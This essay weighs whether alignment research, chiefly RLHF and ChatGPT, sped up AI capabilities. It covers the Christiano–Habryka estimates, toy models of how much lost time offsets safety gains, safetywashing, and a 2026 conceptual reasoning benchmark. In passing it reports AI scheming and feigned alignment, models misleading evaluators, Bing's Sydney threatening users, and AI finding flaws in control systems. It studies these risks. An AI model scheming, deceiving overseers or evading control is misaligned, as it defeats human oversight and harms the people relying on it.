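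OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in the same three steps. The main change was that the contractors now wrote whole conversations for the training data, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. It released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022, and two months later analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users.

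### RLHF in 2026

RLHF is still a standard part of training, but it is no longer the only important use of reinforcement learning in language models. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes InstructGPT's three steps as typical of modern language models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies repeat these steps with new data and often use another AI system instead of a person to judge the responses.

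The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A computer checks whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct, so nobody needs to predict human opinions. *Relax* (2026) credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that this method can teach a model to reason step by step and check its own work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes learning from preferences as giving a model "taste" and notes that developers often skip it in this kind of training.

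Human preferences still matter when training a general assistant. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, includes an RLHF stage to make responses concise, helpful and harmless. This stage uses a ready-made reward model, so the developers did not have to collect new human ratings. Training on one unfiltered set of prompts made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding, an effect known as an alignment tax.

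### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, defended that work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that it had made harder alignment research possible. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. In others, people use AI assistants to evaluate work too complicated to check alone. These proposals all require a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such learning was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems it raised. Once RLHF worked, researchers could also study its failures in real systems, such as a model that misleads the people evaluating it.

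He also argued that the capability gain was small. In his view, RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. If RLHF became more valuable, he argued, it was even more certain that someone else would have developed it or found a substitute.

The two arguments seem to conflict, because alignment researchers gained little from having RLHF early if somebody else would soon have built it. Christiano answered that his team had built it before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have built it once it did. If they would have done so in 2023, alignment researchers had a head start of about six years, while companies gained only a few months of better products.

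That is consistent, but the head start was valuable only if researchers could use it. Christiano conceded that most follow-up methods had not worked well on GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Researchers could perhaps have waited for others to build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against his work having had much effect. He also did not think all research on RLHF was worthwhile, and wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure.

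### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared, commented that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. Earlier chatbots had been hard to control and sometimes embarrassed the companies that released them. RLHF gave developers a flexible way to stop a model from saying controversial things, which he thought would have been much harder with written examples. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and therefore credited it with most of ChatGPT's success.

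Habryka also denied that others were about to do the same. He wrote that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, though the gap was actually about two and a half years. He excluded Anthropic from this claim because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

He overstated the first point, because GPT-3.5 was considerably better than GPT-3 even before RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could try, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, lent this some support in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the chat format had also made training easier, because contractors had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

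### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano found this unreasonable at first. If every product and decision received that much credit, he argued, the total would be far more than all the investment there was. A later comment in the exchange corrected the arithmetic. Independent influences combine by their squares, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate factors could each account for $10 billion:

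√(100 × 10²) = 100

Habryka then explained where his figure might come from. He put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, counting spending inside companies such as Google. He thought it could vary by half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT, the most successful product, needed to account for only 8 to 20 percent of that to reach his figure.

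With investment defined so broadly, Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, which was 2 to 5 percent of the total. He and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring powerful AI. Christiano estimated that a lasting increase of 2 to 5 percent would bring it one or two weeks sooner, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it one to four weeks sooner. Habryka thought the additional money would be three to five times as effective as most AI investment because it would go more directly into building general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had set off a much more intense race between companies, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks.

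Christiano later added a footnote guessing that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Over those four years, three-tenths of a percent is a little over four days. People have sometimes confused this guess with the estimates above.

| Who estimated | What the estimate covers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | Release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
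| Christiano | Release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano, later | His own work, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |

None of these estimates is for RLHF itself. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano gave no percentage, but he thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF, which would make RLHF's share much smaller.

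### Supervised training as a substitute

What would have happened without RLHF depends largely on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made with supervised training alone. In the InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the model trained with RLHF in about 73 percent of comparisons and the supervised model in about 27 percent.

One commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad responses than to improve good ones. A few bad responses can be enough to stop a release, so average preference may not decide whether a company can sell a chatbot. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence for his view because he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But he relied on an outsider's guess about the training, and another commenter replied that Microsoft seemed to have done RLHF badly, since older models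 without it did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

Schulman's account is better evidence, because he knew how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. When Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's publicly available training tools, Schulman said that one round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough. With several rounds, in which people edited the model's own responses, "you could have gotten pretty close but it would have been non-trivial". His answer suggests that a substitute existed, as Christiano said, but that it would have taken real work, as Habryka said.

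The substitute would also have borrowed from RLHF. Schulman said the process would look "a bit more like RL". OpenAI had already trained one GPT-3.5 model to imitate the responses that people rated highest, which some researchers count as RLHF. Since then, developers have widely adopted direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Nathan Lambert, in a book also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers the preference data hard to replace. The 2017 method's reinforcement learning therefore seems easier to replace than its human comparisons.

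### Whether others would have built it

Academic researchers were already using human feedback before OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cite work on dialogue and translation from 2016 to 2019. Google also had chatbots, though Schulman remembered them as more for entertainment than for practical help. The idea was public, but nobody outside OpenAI had made a popular product with it before ChatGPT.

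Christiano's main candidate for a replacement was Schulman himself, a reinforcement learning specialist who Christiano said would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Schulman confirmed to Patel that GPT-3 changed his and his team's direction. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety, so other safety researchers might have talked him out of it. That seems unlikely to have delayed RLHF for long, since a long delay would have required persuading every other capable team too.

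Christiano also expected that people would have noticed the progress in language models by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on its own, ChatGPT brought that excitement forward by about 15 weeks. AI progress should have moved forward by less, because it also depends on things that excitement does not change. The upper half of Habryka's range is therefore hard to defend. This argument limits only how much acceleration can be credited to the timing of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so without the method both products might have been worse or later.

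Both men may also have left out part of RLHF's effect. Lambert describes today's wider set of training methods as having grown around RLHF, and early training with verifiable rewards used similar algorithms. If RLHF sped up the development of those methods, it deserves some credit for the reasoning models that followed. However, the success of verifiable rewards also shows how much companies stood to gain from reinforcement learning, with or without human feedback, which is a reason to think someone else would soon have tried it on language models.

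### What the extra money did

The assumption about how money affects progress has the least evidence. Christiano's conversion from investment to weeks and Habryka's multiplier were not based on data, and both men said they were guessing.

The result also depends on what counts as AI investment. Another commenter thought the total was far too high, because $50 billion at each of four large companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company, when each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 in total. The commenter suggested about $50 billion for the large companies together. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20 percent increase. If Christiano's conversion holds for increases that large, it gives 8 to 10 weeks, which is within Habryka's range without any multiplier.

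AI investment has risen steeply since 2023, as one would expect if ChatGPT started a race. But the models also became much more useful, which would have attracted investors anyway. Without a comparable world in which OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT, it is impossible to tell from the rise in spending which of the two estimates was closer.

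## Whether capability gains count for or against alignment research

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about by how many weeks ChatGPT had sped up AI development, but both counted the speedup as a drawback. It would be strange to treat most spinoffs this way. If a collider leads to a better hospital scanner three years early, patients get three more years of better scans. If alignment research brings more capable AI forward by three weeks, people also get useful AI sooner, but anyone trying to make it safe has three weeks less to do so.

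People disagree about whether the yearly value of AI capability gains is positive in the credit formula (yearly value × years brought forward × share of the cause). Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and thinks the dangers are small will use a positive number, and the formula then works as it does for a scanner, but someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone will use a negative one. Capability gains can also reduce some dangers, because a smarter AI is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading the situation. Most people who argue about alignment research already think the dangers are large, and they want to know whether research that makes AI both safer and more capable leaves the world safer overall.

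### Why a negative alignment tax might help

If an aligned model costs 5 percent more to run, this "alignment tax" gives a company under pressure from rivals a reason to skip alignment. If the tax is negative, meaning the aligned model is cheaper or better, even a careless company will want it. RLHF spread this way, as developers adopted it largely because customers preferred the results. Optimists hope for a method that prevents catastrophes and also improves products so much that any company without it would fall behind.

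A company can adopt a safety method without using it to make its systems safer. Developers who use RLHF choose what the human raters reward, and they could tell the raters to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness. Similarly, a developer can make an AI system think through the consequences of an action before taking it. This makes the system more capable even if it checks only whether the action will work. Checking whether the action is also ethical takes slightly longer, so developers who benefit from the technique still give up a little speed to use it safely.

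A negative average tax also doesn't mean that safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI. Suppose nine out of ten alignment methods pay for themselves, but the tenth, which stops a very capable system from deceiving its developers, adds 20 percent to the cost. The average could easily be negative, and a company in a hurry would still skip the tenth method.

Another argument is that better models can help with alignment research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from the view that the most likely route to disaster is AI "slop", meaning work that looks convincing but is wrong, rather than AI that plots against people. If so, alignment and capability researchers both want AI systems whose work is correct.

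Commercial value also attracts funding. A company will pay a large team to stop its chatbot from misleading customers, but it has less reason to pay for a theory of how future machines might mislead their makers. However, the research that attracts commercial funding most easily deserves less credit, because it would probably have happened anyway. Redwood Research, in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), expects companies to solve most of the alignment problems that show up quickly in ordinary use, and sees no clear reason why outsiders would solve them better.

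Safety research that makes a product good enough to sell can also do harm. Nobody could sell a cleaning robot that sometimes injured babies. If safety researchers fix that fault but miss a rarer and much worse one, their work helps put a dangerous machine on the market. This is most worrying if AI systems fail suddenly, with no smaller accidents to give warning. If the failures get worse gradually, each fix does some good.

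Few alignment researchers want to avoid capability gains altogether. In a survey of more than a hundred who had received grants, most disagreed that alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities should not be done. But "some probability" could mean one in a million, so a researcher could disagree with the statement and still oppose work that is likely to advance capabilities.

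### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, does not accept that research is good on balance just because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He distinguishes parallel work, which many people can do at once, from serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Thousands of researchers could study how a model behaves in different situations, but finding the right concepts for thinking about artificial minds might take a few people many years. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on flawed concepts before anyone finds better ones.

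In his example, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and do them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. But if a project immediately completes all the five-year pieces and brings powerful AI forward by two years, only 24 years remain for work that takes 25.

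The example shows that a ratio of alignment progress to capability progress can mislead, but not that alignment needs so much serial work. Soares's critics object that he offers little evidence for this, or that capability research needs less. If powerful AI also depends on a series of slow discoveries, a small capability gain from alignment research would hardly change when that AI arrives. Soares does not oppose all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He is more favourable to theoretical work, because more of it is serial and companies are less likely to use it.

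AI might also shorten the serial work. Redwood Research imagines AI researchers working at about 50 times human speed, which would reduce 25 years of thinking to six months. But this would help only if the AI were good at conceptual work and people could trust its output.

### When the net effect changes sign

A simple model can show how much time a project can lose and still succeed. Suppose powerful AI is three years away, and making it safe requires both parallel and serial work. The parallel work has a 50 percent chance of being ready in time. The serial work is equally likely to take any length of time from one year to eleven, so it has a 20 percent chance of being finished within three years. If the two chances are independent, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent.

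A new project raises the first chance from 50 to 52 percent, even after allowing for lost time, but also makes AI arrive sooner. The serial work could finish at any point in the last 24 months of the three years, out of a possible range of 120 months, and each lost month removes one of those 24:

chance of success = 0.52 × (24 − months lost) ÷ 120

| Months lost | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No project | 10.00% |
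| 0 | 10.40% |
| 0.5 | 10.18% |
| 1 | 9.97% |
| 2 | 9.53% |

The project does more harm than good if it brings advanced AI closer by more than about four weeks. Christiano's estimate of this effect for the release of ChatGPT was within that limit, and Habryka's was well above it. A project with the benefit assumed here and the same effect on timelines would therefore have helped by Christiano's estimate but done more harm than good by Habryka's.

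All these inputs are invented, and changing them moves the break-even point a long way. If the project raised the chance of finishing the parallel work to 60 percent, it would break even at a loss of four months. If AI were six years away instead of three, the original project would break even at a loss of about ten weeks, because each lost month would be a smaller share of the time left. If alignment needed no serial work, the project would help however much time was lost, because the 52 percent already accounts for the effect on parallel work.

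Another calculation suggests that most alignment research is far from the point where it does more harm than good. It assumes that:

- 10 percent of AI researchers work on safety;
- each of them speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as someone who works on capabilities directly;
- losing a month does ten times as much harm as an extra month of safety progress does good.

For each month of progress safety researchers make, they bring powerful AI forward by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months. Multiplying by ten gives a harm equal to a tenth of the benefit, or a hundredth if only 1 percent of researchers work on safety.

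The second assumption is the most disputed. If safety researchers add as much to capabilities as other researchers do, the harm equals the benefit. Some people think safety researchers add ten times as much, because they took the idea of very powerful AI seriously before others did. That would make the harm ten times the benefit. The calculation also leaves out companies. People worried about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies may have sped up AI more than any research paper those people wrote.

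A field-wide average doesn't show whether a particular project is worthwhile, because projects differ. RLHF, for example, clearly did more for products than most alignment research did. But avoiding every topic with commercial uses would slow safety research. If researchers gave up 30 percent of their topics, they would probably lose more than 30 percent of their progress, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

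The calls in 2026 to slow AI development make time look more valuable still. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, although he opposes a general pause.

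In the model above, two extra months without the project would raise the chance of success from 10 to 10.8 percent, provided that people used those months for the serial work. That is more than the project could achieve even if it used up no time.

### When "safety" is a label for ordinary progress

A project's alignment progress is hard to measure, partly because many safety tests also measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capabilities. A company could therefore improve such a score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research, and present the result as progress on safety.

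The improvement might be real. If a larger model makes fewer false statements, its users are better off. But the safety researchers did not cause the improvement, so they should not get credit, just as NASA should not get credit for Teflon. The correlations are limited evidence, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work. A low correlation also does not make a test good, since a test that gave random scores would have a low correlation too.

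The models in that comparison are now more than two years old. Since then, some safety researchers have started trying to improve what they themselves call a capability, because they think safety research needs it.

### The 2026 dispute over conceptual reasoning

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure of how well AI systems reason about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. Such questions are common in philosophy and in planning for advanced AI. The researchers, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, expect AI to do much of the work of reducing AI risk. They think what matters is how soon it can do that work compared with when it becomes dangerous, so they suggest selectively improving the relevant skills.

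Their index combines three tests:

- Models rate arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and get a higher score the closer they come to expert ratings. This counts for 60 percent.
- Models give probabilities or preferences, and the test checks whether they are consistent. For example, a model should not think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. This counts for 20 percent.
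- Models answer multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or it deals with copies of itself. This also counts for 20 percent.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would score only about 85 on the ratings and 91 overall, because human experts disagree. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

In its plan for handing safety research to AI, Redwood Research warns that more capable models are more likely to scheme, meaning that they pretend to be aligned while pursuing their own aims. It therefore recommends handing over to models only slightly above the minimum ability needed. If researchers could improve conceptual reasoning on its own, a company could reach that minimum with a model that is weaker overall and perhaps safer. Redwood Research still considers a rushed handover very risky and would much prefer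 more time.

Wei Dai, in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), suggests a different benefit. A model that was good at strategy might recognise that letting AI improve itself was too dangerous, and help people bring about a pause. Dai adds that the plan could backfire if the model was not aligned. It could also fail because AI companies have the best models and could use their strategic skill to argue against a pause.

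Sceptics reply that AI systems are bad at alignment research for the same reasons that they are bad at inventing new ways to train AI. They have poor judgement, struggle with messy conceptual questions and become unreliable when nobody can check their answers. Fixing these weaknesses would therefore speed up both kinds of research, and companies would copy the fix. The sceptics' example is the discovery that language models gave better answers when told to "think step by step". This helped to inspire the reasoning models that companies later built, although it had looked like a harmless way to get more out of existing models.

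They also doubt that conceptual skill is the main thing missing. People can't safely hand alignment research to an AI that is brilliant at philosophy but flatters them or hides its aims, so working directly on whether AI is trustworthy might help more. Redwood Research mostly leaves scheming out of its discussion by assuming developers have already dealt with it. Better AI also does not speed up all safety work equally. Someone trying to get a law through Congress might gain little from having next year's models now, whereas an AI company would gain a great deal.

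Supporters answer that a model can improve at one skill without improving at everything. An Ainu speaker with a good collection of texts could probably make a model much better at Ainu, an endangered language of northern Japan, and nobody would expect the model to become better at designing AI. Philosophy overlaps more with AI research than Ainu does, but supporters say capability researchers often dismiss philosophy datasets as too far from customers' needs to be much help.

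The index gives each side some support. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other tests but not on this one, so conceptual reasoning is at least partly separate from other skills. But scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, well before Cooper and colleagues published the index, so most of the improvement so far has probably come from ordinary progress. They loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling on rating arguments in about a year, which leaves little time for a deliberate effort to make a difference.

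The project's supporters may also expect too much from one piece of work. A page on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, describes related work that began as preparation for research on a specialised question in decision theory. The team also expected it to have many benefits for AI safety. They may be right, but it is suspiciously convenient that work begun for one purpose would also serve another, so it should be compared with work aimed directly at AI safety.

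### If outsiders add little harm

Supporters also reply that outsiders can hardly speed up general capabilities. AI companies already spend heavily on improving skills such as programming and AI research, so a small group of safety researchers is unlikely to find a large improvement that the companies would not soon have found themselves.

If companies would soon make the same discovery anyway, a safety team does less harm by making it first, but the possible benefit is also smaller. Suppose the team finds a way to improve general reasoning. Others would have taken ten more weeks to find it if companies were not looking, but because they are, it would have taken only one. The team has brought forward both the dangers and the help with alignment research by only one week. If the trade was bad at ten weeks, it is probably still bad at one, though less so.

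Supporters therefore need to show that companies neglect the skill they want to improve. They can't easily claim both that large gains in conceptual reasoning are achievable and that outsiders can't affect capabilities, unless conceptual reasoning is largely separate from those capabilities. Some supporters accept this, and see a greater danger in neglected skills that would help an AI take power, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to control it. Few people are trying to train those skills, so an outsider who improved them by accident could do real harm.

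The best candidate for work outside AI companies is a skill that the companies neglect, that safety research needs, and that is of little use for building more powerful AI or escaping human control. Moral philosophy may come close. An experiment could train two copies of the same model, one with extra philosophical arguments and one with the same amount of other text, and compare how well they do at philosophy and AI research. One sceptic has said they would change their mind if they saw a clear example of a narrow improvement from a method that did not carry over to other skills.
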